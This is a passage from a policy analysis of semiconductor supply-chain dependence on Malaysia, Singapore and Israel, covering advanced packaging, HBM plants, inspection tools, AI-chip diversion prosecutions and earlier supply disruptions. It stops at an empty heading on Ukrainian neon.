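Intel's advanced-packaging complex in Penang, called Pelican, was still a shell in 2023. Intel slowed the work because it did not expect its own chips or those of outside customers to fill the plant. Hardwareluxx's *Packaging in Malaysia* reports that Intel had spent about $7 billion by December 2025 and needed only another $200 million to finish, which matches the extra RM860 million that Kamil (2026) reports in *Anwar*. By then, Intel had cancelled projects in Germany and Poland and decided to concentrate assembly and testing in Malaysia and Vietnam.

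Demand for AI chips probably explains the restart. TSMC was short of advanced packaging capacity. Jacobs reports that Intel was discussing packaging with Google and Amazon, which both design their own accelerators. Intel's finance chief raised his forecast for packaging revenue from hundreds of millions of dollars to "well north of $1 billion".

In March 2026 Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said the complex would begin operations later that year, starting with assembly and testing for advanced packaging (Malay Mail, *Anwar says Intel boss Tan Lip Bu has outlined Malaysia investment*, 2026). In October Intel was expanding advanced packaging in New Mexico and Malaysia (Tom's Hardware, *Intel shifts production capacity from consumer to server CPUs*). This expansion fits the Malaysian timetable but does not confirm that the new complex is already packaging accelerators.

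Even at full capacity, Pelican would not make Malaysia irreplaceable. Intel also runs EMIB lines in New Mexico, and South Korean media expect the packaging company Amkor to offer the same method at its plant in Songdo. Intel also decides how much Pelican produces. It slowed construction when orders were weak and resumed when they improved, and the Malaysian government could do little to influence either decision.

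### Micron's Malaysian plants and the local firms

Micron assembles and tests memory and storage products in Penang and Muar. In 2024 Nikkei reported that Micron was considering making HBM in Malaysia, but the company later announced a plant in Singapore instead.

Malaysian companies mostly do simpler work. Inari, one of the largest, packages radio chips for smartphones, and others assemble chips for cars or build test equipment. The Star's *RM185mil to drive advanced chip packaging* (2026) describes a project meant to move these companies beyond basic assembly and testing. The state is paying RM92 million and industry RM93 million. Five companies (SkyeChip, Inari, FusionAP, Pentamaster Instrumentation and NSW Automation) are to work with universities on a test chip for HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory.

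RM185 million is about $45 million, and Micron is spending more than 150 times as much on its Singapore plant alone. A successful test chip would show that Malaysian engineers understand the technology, but not that they can mass-produce stacked memory with few failures. Malaysia also doesn't make the memory chips that go into HBM, so a local packager would have to buy them from companies that prefer to stack their own. The project may train useful engineers, but it is unlikely to give Malaysia an independent position in AI memory within the next few years.

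### Singapore's memory plant and older factories

Singapore will soon have a more direct role in accelerator production. Micron moved the first production tool into its HBM packaging plant there on 19 November 2026 and expects the first output in early 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *美光新加坡HBM先進封裝廠首部機台移入 2027年初首批產出* (2026). It had planned to begin operations in 2026. Micron (2026) expects the plant to "contribute meaningfully" to its HBM supply during 2027.

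The market for HBM is so concentrated that one new site matters. Counterpoint Research estimates that SK Hynix had 50% of the market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18% (cited in 권, 2026, *마이크론, HBM4 증설 속 대만 신공장 차질…삼성·SK 추격 변수*). If Micron's Singapore plant packaged half of the company's HBM, it would handle about 9% of the world's output. Losing the plant for two years, with no stocks or spare capacity, would remove 9% of 24 months' output, or about 2.2 months of world supply. Micron's Taiwanese lines could probably make up some of this, but not much while memory is scarce. Micron had sold 75% of its 2027 memory production by November 2026.

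Most of Singapore's other factories make less advanced products. The country accounts for around 10% of all chip production, according to *Why Singapore is the only Southeast Asian country in Pax Silica* (Ang, 2025). GlobalFoundries and Taiwan's UMC make older kinds of processor and control chips there, and VSMC, a joint venture of Taiwan's Vanguard and NXP, is building another such factory. Micron makes NAND flash, the memory that stores data when the power is off. It is adding a NAND factory at a cost of about $24 billion over ten years, and wafer production there should begin in the second half of 2028. AI data centres use a lot of NAND, but Samsung, SK Hynix and Japan's Kioxia also make it.

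Malaysia and Singapore also matter because they make chipmaking tools. Two American companies have plants there. Applied Materials builds deposition and other equipment in Singapore, and Lam Research has its largest factory in Penang. Shutting down these plants would delay new chip factories around the world. The United States has already limited what the two governments could permit. In December 2024 it applied its foreign direct product rule to certain tools made in Malaysia and Singapore, though it exempted Japan and the Netherlands.

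### The bonding-tool makers

Two important makers of packaging equipment are headquartered in Singapore. Kulicke and Soffa, the world leader in wire bonders, began in Pennsylvania and is listed on Nasdaq. ASMPT grew out of the Dutch toolmaker ASM International and is listed in Hong Kong. CSET's count of advanced-packaging tools excludes bonders, so it doesn't reflect this part of Singapore's position.

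Both companies also make thermocompression bonders, which press a chip into place with heat while keeping thousands of tiny contacts aligned. Memory makers use these machines to stack HBM. But South Korea's Hanmi sells more of them for this purpose, and BESI of the Netherlands leads in hybrid bonding, which joins copper directly to copper. A coalition that included South Korea and the Netherlands would therefore have other suppliers of bonders for the newest packages. Kulicke and Soffa's wire bonders would be harder to replace at first because packagers use so many of them, though packagers could keep their existing machines running if they had spare parts.

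The two toolmakers, ASMPT and Kulicke and Soffa, matter more to a denial coalition. CXMT, China's main producer of the memory chips used in HBM, needs precise bonders to stack them. If South Korea and the Netherlands stopped selling these machines to China, the two companies could take over some of the sales. To prevent that, the coalition would need either Singapore to refuse export permits or the United States to have rules that covered the machines.

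### Plants the governments do not own

Few of the important plants belong to companies that the Malaysian or Singaporean government could direct. Intel, Micron, Infineon and NXP run their own sites in Malaysia. In 2016 the Chinese company Tongfu bought 85% of AMD's packaging plant in Penang, which still packages AMD processors. A Chinese fund also owns 40% of SilTerra, a Malaysian maker of older types of chips.

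The Singaporean state once owned much more of the industry. It created the chipmaker Chartered Semiconductor in 1987, but an Abu Dhabi investor bought the company in 2009 and merged it into GlobalFoundries. Temasek, the state investment company, also controlled the packaging firm STATS ChipPAC until China's JCET bought it in 2015. A Chinese investment firm bought UTAC, another Singaporean packager, in 2020.

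Neither Malaysia nor Singapore can tell Micron which customers should get its HBM. Admitting Malaysia to a coalition would also not give the coalition control of the Penang plant that packages AMD's processors, since the plant's main owner would still be Chinese.

### How long a replacement would take

A new packaging plant needs a cleanroom, tools, trained staff and customer approval. Companies can order the tools and train the staff while builders work on the cleanroom.

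| Plant | Work | Milestones | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| NXP, near Kuala Lumpur | Ordinary packaging and testing | Start of construction August 2026; output planned from early 2028 | 17 to 19 months |
| Micron, Singapore | HBM packaging | Start of construction January 2025; first tool November 2026; output planned for early 2027 | About two years |
| Intel, Penang | Advanced packaging | Decision to finish December 2025; start planned for late 2026 | About one year with the shell already built |
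| Chipbond, Penang | Solder bumps, packaging and testing | Own checks due by the end of 2025; customers' checks by March 2026 | About three months for customer approval |

NXP is expanding a site where it has worked since 1972 and will more than double its output there, according to IO+'s *NXP breaks ground on major new chip plant in Malaysia* (2026). The 17-month schedule is fast for a new building, helped by the managers, trained staff and customers NXP already has nearby. The starting date for Micron's plant comes from DoNews' *美光新加坡HBM封装厂首台设备入驻，预计2027年初量产*. An AI model wrote that news item, but the date agrees with Micron's announcement at the time.

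Chipbond, a Taiwanese packager, planned to finish its internal checks before customers began theirs, according to Evertiq's *Chipbond opens advanced semiconductor facility in Penang* (2026). Three months may be enough to approve a familiar process. Customers would probably want longer for an accelerator, because they have to check that the joints survive repeated heating and cooling. A shortage of trained staff can also delay a project. Micron's HBM plant will create about 1,400 jobs. Operators can learn a machine in months, but engineers who can find the cause of a rare bonding fault take years to train. Micron can send some of these engineers from Taiwan, while a newcomer would have none to send.

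For ordinary packaging, a coalition should therefore allow six to twelve months if others have empty cleanroom space, and 18 months to two years if they must build it. For advanced packaging, an experienced company would need two to three years from the start of construction to reach high-volume production, and a newcomer would need longer.

Even these estimates may be optimistic in a boom. Three of six planned AI packaging and substrate plants have target dates in 2029, and only Micron's has a stated start before 2028, according to Voltgrid News' *Half of Six AI Packaging Plants Target 2029* (2026). SK Hynix has already delayed its start by a year. Local disputes can also cause delays. In November 2026, Bloomberg reported that Micron had effectively stopped building a new factory in Taoyuan, Taiwan, during a dispute with its union.

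### Servers that went to Malaysia

Singapore accounted for 18% of Nvidia's revenue in the financial year that ended in January 2025, but its government said that only about 1% of Nvidia's chips physically came to the country, according to The Standard's *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud*. The 18% was based on customers' billing locations, which don't show where the chips are. Nvidia later began to sort its revenue by the location of customers' headquarters, which also doesn't show where the chips are, and the United States, Taiwan and China then made up 98% of the total.

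An anonymous tip led Singaporean police to one group of servers that did pass through the country. They raided 22 locations in February 2025, and prosecutors charged three men with fraud the next day. The American server makers Dell and Super Micro had supplied the servers to companies in Singapore, which sent them on to Malaysia. CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports* quotes the home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, as saying that Singapore had "no visibility beyond our borders" and did not know whether Malaysia was the final destination. He asked Malaysia and the United States for information.

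The charges concern lies to suppliers, because Singapore is prosecuting under its own fraud laws rather than American export controls. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case*, prosecutors allege that between November 2023 and February 2025 officers of the Aperia group told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that one of its companies would be the end user. In July 2026 prosecutors also charged four companies, and police took control of a bungalow worth about S$55 million.

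By November 2026 five people and six companies faced charges, according to Fakti's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore*. The newest defendant's two companies had acquired 917 servers, worth more than $100 million, from Aperia. They are due in court again on 4 January 2027. No verdict had been reported nearly two years after the first arrests.

If each of the 917 servers held eight accelerators, they would contain about 7,300 in total. The true number is probably lower, because the servers' average price was only about $110,000, while a server with eight of Nvidia's leading chips cost well over $200,000. But even half of 7,300 would exceed the 2,048 accelerators that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported using to train its V3 model. The authorities have not shown that these servers reached China or that all of them contained Nvidia chips.

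Police are also investigating Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* reports that police did not find enough evidence to charge a former executive but are still investigating the company and six other people. The companies in this investigation also bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia.

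These cases do not measure how much smuggling passes through the two states. American prosecutors have accused three people associated with Super Micro of helping to smuggle at least $2.5 billion of technology to China, about 25 times the value of the 917 servers. Singapore's investigations show that it is willing to prosecute but that its police lose track of a server once it crosses into Malaysia.

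### Malaysia's permit rule

On 14 July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry announced that anyone exporting high-performance AI chips of American origin needs a permit. The rule also covers chips that only pass through the country. It is based on Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act of 2010, which requires companies to notify the authorities at least 30 days before they ship an unlisted item that they know or suspect will be used for a forbidden purpose.

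The rule gives customs officers a legal reason to stop a shipment, which they previously lacked for many AI chips. But it depends on honest paperwork, and smugglers can mislabel servers. It also doesn't cover a Chinese company that rents accelerators in a Malaysian data centre and uses them over the internet, because no chip leaves the country.

In November 2026 Malaysia was investigating alleged re-exports of AI chips and had asked Washington to clarify its latest restrictions, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said his ministry would notify 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington formally set out its requirements. These projects give the United States considerable influence because most will want American accelerators.

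### A trade agreement that never took effect

The Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, which Malaysia and the United States signed on 26 October 2025, would go much further than the permit rule. It commits Malaysia to align with American export controls and to keep its companies from backfilling. In return, the United States lowered its tariff on Malaysian goods to 19% and exempted 1,711 products.

The agreement takes effect only after both sides exchange written notices that they have ratified it, according to Malay Mail's *Malaysia-US trade pact to take effect only after exchange of ratification notices* (2026). They had not exchanged these notices when the US Supreme Court struck down the underlying tariffs in February 2026. Malay Mail's *Johari* (2026) reports that Johari called the agreement "null and void" the next month. Eight members of parliament asked whether either government had formally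 ended it, and received no clear answer.

Johari's later statements suggest that the agreement is inactive but could still be revived. In July he promised to consult members of parliament before deciding on ratification, according to The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026). In late November Malaysia was still negotiating to keep total American tariffs at or below 19%, according to The News' *Which Asian nations have reached trade agreements with Trump?* (2026).

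A coalition cannot count on the agreement's export-control terms. Malaysia accepted them to avoid high tariffs, and its interest in them faded when a court removed the threat. A new tariff threat might revive them, but a promise made under such pressure may not survive a change in American law or a Malaysian election. The July 2025 permit rule is narrower but more dependable, because Malaysia already applies it under its own law.

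### Selling to both blocs

Malaysia has good commercial reasons to avoid choosing a side. It exported about RM233 billion of goods to the United States in 2025, and China is its largest trading partner. The members of parliament who questioned the trade agreement cited the country's long-standing policy of "active neutrality", according to Malay Mail's *Is the US trade deal officially cancelled?* (2026).

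Neutrality also attracts factories. *Southeast Asia shifts from test-and-pack to multi-center advanced packaging hub* (Shu, 2026) reports that some customers want supply chains without China and others want them without the United States. Penang can serve both, though perhaps only from separate buildings. If Malaysia joined a coalition against China, it could lose Chinese investment and orders, and it would expect compensation.

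Malaysia's agreement with Arm is instead meant to earn more from each chip. In 2025 the government agreed to pay Arm $250 million over ten years for licences and training that local companies can use to design chips. According to *Malaysia Leveraging ARM IP To Fast Track Semiconductor Chip Design*, the economy minister has since launched six locally developed chips with estimated combined sales of RM300 million. That would be a modest return on about RM1 billion of public money, although the deal has years to run and designers trained under it may produce more valuable chips later. The agreement does not make Malaysia more independent of the coalition's likely members, because Britain and the United States can restrict Arm's most advanced designs.

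### The six questions applied

The estimates assume, as before, that buyers have made no preparations.

| Question | Malaysia | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Does frontier hardware need it? | Indirectly, for host processors and power chips; more directly if Intel wins accelerator orders | Yes for Micron's HBM from 2027; indirectly for tools and ordinary chips |
| Share and spare capacity | About 13% of all packaging and testing, on an old figure; little of advanced packaging | Perhaps 9% of HBM packaging later; little spare capacity elsewhere |
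| Replacement time | Six months to two years for ordinary packaging; two to three years for advanced | Two to three years for HBM packaging; one to two for bonding tools |
| Who can stop the sale? | Malaysia at the border; Washington through American owners and tools | Singapore at the border; Washington through Micron and other American firms |
| Likely conduct | Withholding unlikely; backfilling and diversion possible | Withholding unlikely; diversion possible despite active policing |
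| Can a coalition secure it without admission? | Supply yes, through the owners; enforcement only with Malaysian help | Supply yes, through the owners; enforcement only with Singaporean help |

A coalition that wants secure supply has little reason to give anything in return for either state's membership. In the invented example with a 13% share, a cut-off led to the loss of 0.8 months' output. If membership lowered the risk of a cut-off by two percentage points, admitting Malaysia would save an average of about half a day's ordinary packaging. The same reduction for Singapore would save an average of a little over a day's HBM output, assuming its plant reaches 9% of world supply. Contracts with Intel and Micron for spare capacity in other countries would protect the coalition better, because they would also help after a flood, a strike or a pandemic.

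Denying chips to China would require both governments' help, but they would not necessarily have to join the coalition. Singapore has signed Pax Silica, but an agreement with Singapore alone would leave a gap, because companies placed orders there and sent the servers to Malaysia, which has not signed. Malaysia might agree to inspections of its data centres in exchange for reliable access to accelerators. This would cost the coalition less than compensating Malaysia for the Chinese business it would risk by joining. A coalition that wants to count chips could use the same inspections to check where accelerators end up, though for now it would have to start its count at the packaging plants in Taiwan.

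## Israel: chip design and inspection tools

Israel's main chip-design teams, like most of the plants in Malaysia and Singapore, belong to foreign companies. They design network equipment for Nvidia, server chips for Amazon and processors for Intel. Several companies also develop tools in Israel that check wafers and packages for faults.

### Why thousands of accelerators need fast links

A single accelerator would take far too long to train a large AI model, so developers divide the training data among thousands of them. Each accelerator works through its portion and calculates how to change the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The accelerators then exchange and average these changes so they all continue with the same model. They repeat this many thousands of times, and each time all of them wait for the slowest link.

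Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters and the correction to each one takes two bytes, so the corrections total 140 gigabytes. With a common averaging method, every accelerator has to send about twice that much. *Nvidia’s advantage is in connectivity born in Israel*, from the Israeli business newspaper Globes, gives the link speeds of three generations of Nvidia accelerators. The table combines those speeds with an invented figure of ten seconds for the calculation between exchanges.

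| Generation | Link speed per accelerator | Time to exchange corrections | Share of time spent waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 400 gigabits a second | 5.6 seconds | 36% |
| Blackwell | 800 gigabits a second | 2.8 seconds | 22% |
| Rubin | 1,600 gigabits a second | 1.4 seconds | 12% |

Real systems waste less time, because they start sending corrections before the calculation finishes and accelerators in the same rack have faster links. But faster accelerators make the problem worse. If the calculation took five seconds and the links stayed at Hopper's speed, the accelerators would wait more than half the time.

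### What Nvidia's Israeli teams design

Nvidia paid about $6.9 billion for Mellanox, the Israeli company behind its networking business. By November 2026 it had about 6,000 employees in Israel, roughly twice as many as in October 2023, according to Globes' *Nvidia CEO’s plight sends nervous shock waves across Israel*. JNS's *Nvidia’s massive Israel expansion* lists the product lines they work on:

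- Quantum and Spectrum switches direct data between machines. Quantum uses InfiniBand, a standard in which a sender transmits only when the receiver has room, so the network rarely loses data. Spectrum uses Ethernet, which many more companies support.
- ConnectX network cards link accelerators to the network and can write data straight into another machine's memory.
- BlueField data processors take over storage, encryption and security work from the host processor.
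- NVLink connects the accelerators within a rack.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in January 2026 that "four out of six chips" the company develops came from Israel. He probably meant the six chips of the Rubin generation, four of which move data. The other two are the accelerator and the host processor.

Nvidia's networking business brought in $17.5 billion in the quarter to July 2026, about 18% of the company's revenue. Globes credits all of it to Israel. CTech's *Nvidia’s Israeli networking business is booming, and so is its economic footprint* estimates that around 70% relies on technology from Mellanox and the Israeli centres, which would make Israel's share about 13% of Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia doesn't publish a breakdown by country. Even the lower figure is a poor guide to what a coalition would lose at once, because all manufacturing, assembly and packaging of these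 products happens outside Israel.

### Amazon's chips and Intel's factory

Amazon's chip designers work for Annapurna Labs, an Israeli start-up that Amazon bought in 2015. Amazon's *Senior Chip Design Engineer, Nitro Team* (2026), a job notice for Tel Aviv, describes their three main products. Trainium is an AI accelerator, Graviton is an Arm-based server processor, and Nitro is a controller that manages networking in every server Amazon rents out. Amazon says its chip business earns revenue at an annual rate of over $25 billion.

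Amazon was hiring for Nitro and Graviton in Tel Aviv in 2026, but its Annapurna Labs also has staff in Austin and Boston. Experienced designers outside Israel could therefore take over some of the work. Losing Nitro would cause the most difficulty because all of Amazon's cloud servers use it, including those with Nvidia accelerators.

Intel is still the largest high-tech employer in Israel, with about 8,000 people, according to Ynet's *באינטל ישראל שוב חוששים מפיטורים אחרי קריסת המניה*. It once employed about 12,000. Its design centres are in Haifa, Petah Tikva and Jerusalem. Most of the development work is on processors for personal computers, such as Panther Lake, so Intel's Israeli operation matters less to AI than its size suggests.

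Intel's factory in Kiryat Gat is more closely connected to AI servers because it makes two families of server processors, Sapphire Rapids and Emerald Rapids. Its 10-nanometre process is several generations behind the best, but Nvidia uses an Emerald Rapids processor as the host in its own B200 server. A coalition that lost Arm's designs would therefore depend partly on Kiryat Gat for replacements, at least until Intel made enough of its newer processors elsewhere.

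An accident in October 2026 gave some idea of what losing the factory would cost. Gas escaped during a delivery, two workers died, and production stopped for two weeks. Globes' *Kiryat Gat explosion proves costly for Intel* reports that Intel expected to lose about $300 million in the fourth quarter, or 2% of its forecast revenue. At the same rate, a quarter-long closure would cost about $2 billion, or 13% of revenue. The actual loss would probably be higher, because Intel could fill orders from stock for two weeks but not for three months.

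### Tools that measure wafers and packages

A chip factory has to find mistakes before it spends weeks adding more layers to a faulty wafer. Three groups based in Israel make tools for this.

Nova, in Rehovot, makes tools that measure structures too small to see with an ordinary microscope. Its optical tools shine light on a repeating pattern and compare the reflected colours with a computer model to work out the pattern's width, depth and shape. Its X-ray tools measure the thickness and composition of films that may be only a few atoms thick. These measurements have become more important as chipmakers build transistors with gates wrapped around several thin sheets of silicon, because much of the structure is hidden from above.

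Applied Materials, the American toolmaker, bought two Israeli companies in 1997 and still develops inspection equipment in Rehovot. Some of its machines scan whole wafers with light to find suspected defects. Its electron microscopes take close-up pictures of those defects and measure the width of printed lines.

Camtek makes machines that inspect chips shortly before and during packaging. Twelve Data, a market-data service, lists Camtek's specialities as tiny solder bumps, chiplets (small chips that share a package) and hybrid bonding. A memory stack has thousands of bumps, and one that is too short can fail to connect. Camtek's machines measure the bumps' height and position before the packager joins the parts.

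| Maker | What it measures | Main alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Nova | Shape of hidden structures; thickness and composition of films | KLA and Onto Innovation (United States) |
| Applied Materials in Israel | Line widths and defects on wafers | Hitachi High-Tech (Japan), KLA |
| Camtek | Solder bumps, cracks and surface faults | Onto Innovation, KLA |

KLA is only a partly independent alternative to Israeli suppliers, because it develops and makes some of its measuring tools in Israel. If war or a political dispute stopped all development and production of measuring tools there, buyers would have to rely more on Onto and Hitachi.

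Onto could not replace Camtek immediately either. Camtek (2026) reported record sales of $161.3 million in the third quarter and expects more than $800 million in 2027. Onto's sales in 2024 were about $1 billion, so it would have to grow by most of its 2024 size to take over Camtek's business. Packagers would also need to recalibrate their processes, because two makers' tools can give slightly different readings of the same bump. The change might take one to two years and would disrupt new packaging lines first.

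### Does Israel hold a chokepoint?

In its article on Pax Silica, which Israel has signed, CEPA calls Israel a leader in AI but says it holds no significant chokepoint. Nvidia's managers disagree. Gilad Shainer, who is in charge of Nvidia's networking products, told Globes that the company could not power the newest AI models without the communication chips developed in Israel. He claimed that customers who saved 10% by buying a rival's product could lose 20% of their processing power.

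Shainer sells these products, and Meta's experience suggests a smaller gap than he claims. In 2024 Meta described two clusters of about 24,000 Nvidia accelerators each. One used Nvidia's InfiniBand switches and the other used Ethernet switches, including some from Arista, an American company. Meta tuned both clusters to perform about equally well and trained its largest Llama 3 model on the Ethernet one. Broadcom, also American, sells the chips inside many Ethernet switches. Meta's results are good evidence that buyers can replace Nvidia's switches, but not that they can replace its network cards. No other company offers a substitute for NVLink that works with Nvidia's accelerators.

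As with Arm's designs, factories could keep making current products if the Israeli teams stopped work. Customers would wait longer for software fixes, and later generations would be delayed. In the Rubin example above, the calculation takes ten seconds and the exchange takes 1.4. If the next generation of accelerators doubled in speed but the links did not, the system would do about 11% less work than if both had doubled. If the same happened in the following generation, the loss would be 27%. These figures are close to an upper limit because they assume that sending and calculating never overlap and that nobody else supplies faster links.

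How soon Nvidia could catch up would depend more on its Israeli engineers than on its files. Nvidia can copy the files to California in minutes, although Israeli law restricts the transfer abroad of know-how that companies developed with state research grants. But the files do not record why engineers rejected other designs or which faults appeared in earlier chips. According to Huang, only 1% to 2% of Nvidia's Israeli staff leave each year, and some have been there for 25 years. Few people outside the company therefore have their experience. Mellanox used to take three years to bring out each generation, so a new team would probably need three to five years to reach the same level. If a few hundred senior engineers agreed to move, Nvidia might need only one or two years.

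CEPA is right about the supply of equipment over the next year. Over the next five years, Israel's engineers look more like a chokepoint for Nvidia, but less like one for a coalition that could buy accelerators and switches from several companies. Their importance may also give Israel influence that has little to do with supply. Globes reports that many people believe Nvidia's presence protects Israel from severe economic sanctions, because harm to Israel could hurt the company's share price.

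### Three years of war

The war that began in October 2023 tested whether these teams could keep working. Israel called up about 300,000 reservists in the first weeks, including an estimated 10% to 15% of high-tech workers. Nvidia told investors that a substantial number of its roughly 3,400 employees in the region had been called up, but that the effect on its business was not significant.

If 15% of a team is away for four months and work slows in proportion, the team falls about 18 days behind. The delay would be longer if the missing people were the only ones who understood part of a chip, or if the army called them up repeatedly.

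Nvidia's networking revenue rose from $8.6 billion in the financial year to January 2024 to $31.4 billion two years later. At first, much of this revenue came from products designed before the war, so the schedule of new products is better evidence of wartime design work. During the war, Nvidia moved from a new generation of network chips every three years to one every year. It also hired about 1,000 people a year in Israel and bought two Israeli software companies in 2024, according to CTech. By late 2026 it was offering Spectrum-6 switches and ConnectX-9 cards, which its engineers must have developed largely during the war.

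The war may be doing slower damage. The Israel Innovation Authority's *More than 400,000 Employees in Israeli High-Tech in 2025* records a small fall in high-tech employment in 2024, followed by a recovery. But the authority's *The State of High Tech 2026* finds that more employees are relocating and that a smaller share of Israeli companies' staff and managers work in Israel. Globes' *Treasury cancels Intel grant* reports that Intel stopped expanding Kiryat Gat in June 2024, partly because of the recurring wars and partly because it was short of cash. Intel has since invested in Ireland instead.

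Factories and laboratories are harder to protect than design work. In June 2025 an Iranian missile wrecked laboratories at the Weizmann Institute in Rehovot, the town where Nova and Applied Materials make their tools. Designers can work from another city if they have their files, while a toolmaker would have to rebuild its cleanroom. Camtek's record sales show that it has avoided such damage so far, but it is still vulnerable because it has only a few production sites.

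### China's power over Israeli deals

China has gained some influence over Israel's chip industry through merger review. Its competition law applies to mergers between foreign companies with enough sales in China, even if neither has a factory there. Companies that complete a deal without approval risk penalties in a market they usually want to keep.

In 2022 Intel agreed to buy Tower Semiconductor, an Israeli contract manufacturer, for $5.4 billion. Tower makes older types of chips, including some that send data through optical fibres in AI data centres. Intel abandoned the deal in August 2023 because the Chinese regulator had neither approved nor rejected it by the deadline, and paid Tower $353 million.

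China approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox in 2020, with conditions. Digital Watch's *China’s market watchdog finds Nvidia violated antitrust law* mentions bans on bundling products and on unreasonable trading terms. Nvidia also had to keep supplying Chinese customers without discriminating against them, which became nearly impossible when the United States later restricted exports of advanced accelerators. Nvidia offered China slower versions, and in September 2025 the Chinese regulator made a preliminary finding that this was discriminatory and broke the terms of the approval.

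Fortune (2025) reports that analysts saw the finding as a way to gain leverage in that week's trade talks. The timing supports this view, as does a White House statement in November 2025 that China would end its investigations of American chip companies as part of a truce. The Mellanox case was still unresolved in spring 2026.

Fortune puts the possible fine at 1% to 5% of the previous year's sales in China, while Caixin Global's *China escalates antitrust scrutiny of Nvidia over Mellanox deal* (2025) gives a maximum of 10%. Nvidia's Chinese sales were about $17 billion in the financial year to January 2025, so even the highest fine would be about $1.7 billion, a tenth of one quarter's networking revenue. China could also restrict Nvidia's networking business there, but that threat is weaker now that Nvidia has lost most of its Chinese data-centre sales. The next large purchase of an Israeli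 chip company is more exposed, because a buyer with more Chinese sales would have more to lose.

### Design and tools against the six questions

| Question | Chip design | Inspection tools |
|---|---|---|
| Does frontier hardware need it? | Yes, for new generations of Nvidia's networks and Amazon's servers | Yes, for advanced chips and packages |
| Share and spare capacity | Most of Nvidia's networking development; rivals make switches but not NVLink | Strong positions, with American and Japanese rivals that would need time to expand |
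| Replacement time | None for current products; three to five years for the teams, less if engineers move | One to two years |
| Who can stop the sale? | Washington through the American owners; Israel can hinder transfers of know-how | Israel for exports; Washington for some tools through its own rules |
| Likely conduct | Withholding very unlikely | Withholding unlikely; backfilling in China possible |
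| Can a coalition secure it without admission? | Largely, through Nvidia, Amazon and Intel | Yes for supply; denial needs Israeli or American controls |

Israel would have much to lose by withholding chip designs. CTech found that Nvidia paid $1.287 billion in Israeli corporate tax in its 2026 financial year. Israel also needs American accelerators, and Nvidia and its partners plan to install more than 200,000 there by 2030.

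A coalition that wants secure supply should therefore offer little for Israel's membership. If a cut-off reduced the work done by new accelerators by 11% for two years, the loss would equal 2.6 months of their work. Lowering the risk of a cut-off by one percentage point would save less than a day of that work on average. Nvidia could protect the coalition better by training teams in other countries to maintain and develop the same products.

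Israel's tools matter more to a coalition that wants to deny chips to China, which has long been one of the largest markets for both Nova and Camtek. The American rule of December 2024 that covers certain tools from Malaysia and Singapore also applies to Israel, but Israel could require export licences for machines the rule doesn't cover. The coalition would need Israel's cooperation on those exports, and Israel would probably ask that its American and Japanese competitors accept the same limits.

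## What happened when narrow inputs were cut off

The estimates so far for each state depend on guesses about stocks, spare capacity and replacement time. Five interruptions since 2019 help check those guesses. Japan restricted sales of three chemicals to South Korea, the pandemic closed packaging plants in Malaysia, war stopped neon production in Ukraine, a dispute over the chipmaker Nexperia blocked its exports from China, and another war cut off helium from Qatar. Losing the cheap packaged chips from Malaysia and Nexperia caused by far the most visible damage.

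### Three Japanese chemicals, 2019

On 4 July 2019 Japan began to require a separate licence for each export to South Korea of three materials: hydrogen fluoride (used to etch and clean wafers), EUV photoresists, and fluorinated polyimide (used mostly in flexible screens). Approval could take up to 90 days. The Japanese government said it no longer trusted South Korea's handling of sensitive goods. Seoul called the controls retaliation for recent South Korean court rulings that ordered Japanese companies to compensate wartime forced labourers.

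According to the Korea International Trade Association, Japan supplied 94% of South Korea's imports of the polyimide, 92% of its photoresist and 44% of its hydrogen fluoride in early 2019. The 92% figure covers all photoresist, but the controls applied only to photoresist for EUV machines, which Samsung had just begun to use in volume. The 44% figure understates Japan's importance, because the purest hydrogen fluoride came almost entirely from Japanese companies.

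Press reports estimated that the chipmakers had one to three months of inventory. Japan approved a first shipment of photoresist in early August, but its trade statistics show no hydrogen fluoride exports to South Korea that month. It did not license the liquid form until November.

Neither Samsung nor SK Hynix reported losing production. They were partly lucky, because memory prices had collapsed and demand was weak. Samsung also bought substitute supplies of EUV photoresist from a joint venture between Japan's JSR and imec, whose plant in Belgium was not covered by Japanese export licences. South Korea's Soulbrain expanded its production of very pure hydrogen fluoride within about six months.

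Japanese suppliers suffered more lasting damage. Stella Chemifa, a leading maker of hydrogen fluoride, reported that its operating profit fell about 88% in the July–September quarter of 2019. South Korea's imports of the chemical from Japan fell from about $67 million in 2018 to less than $13 million in 2021. Photoresist was harder to replace, and South Korea still bought roughly three-quarters of it from Japan in 2022. Japan ended the controls in March 2023.

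### Malaysian packaging plants, 2021

Malaysia's government imposed a national lockdown on 1 June 2021, when the country had about 13% of the world's packaging and testing, according to the old figure discussed above. Electronics plants could continue with 60% of their staff, but outbreaks forced some to close for days or weeks. Infineon's plant in Melaka and the Muar plant of STMicroelectronics, a French-Italian chipmaker, were among those that closed.

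The chipmakers lost little. Infineon estimated that it lost tens of millions of euros in revenue. STMicroelectronics sold fewer car chips than it had expected in the third quarter, but its total revenue of $3.2 billion matched the middle of its forecast.

Their customers were hit much harder. In August a Bosch manager in China warned that supplies of a chip for the company's brake-control units had almost stopped because of the closures in Muar. Ford halted production of its F-150 pickup in Kansas City for a week and blamed the pandemic in Malaysia. Toyota cut its September production plan by 360,000 vehicles, or 40%, though some of the missing parts came from Vietnam.

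Toyota's case also shows that stocks can delay a loss without preventing it. After the 2011 earthquake in Japan, the company asked suppliers to hold two to six months of chips. These stocks kept its factories running in early 2021 while competitors closed theirs, but by August the worldwide chip shortage had lasted more than half a year.

The same shortage had left other packagers with little spare capacity. Switching to a plant with a free line can also take months of tests, because carmakers approve a chip together with the plant that packages it. Recovery came mostly from reopening the original plants. From August, the Malaysian government let factories bring back all their workers if most were vaccinated, and Toyota planned normal output for December.

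### Ukrainian neon, 2022

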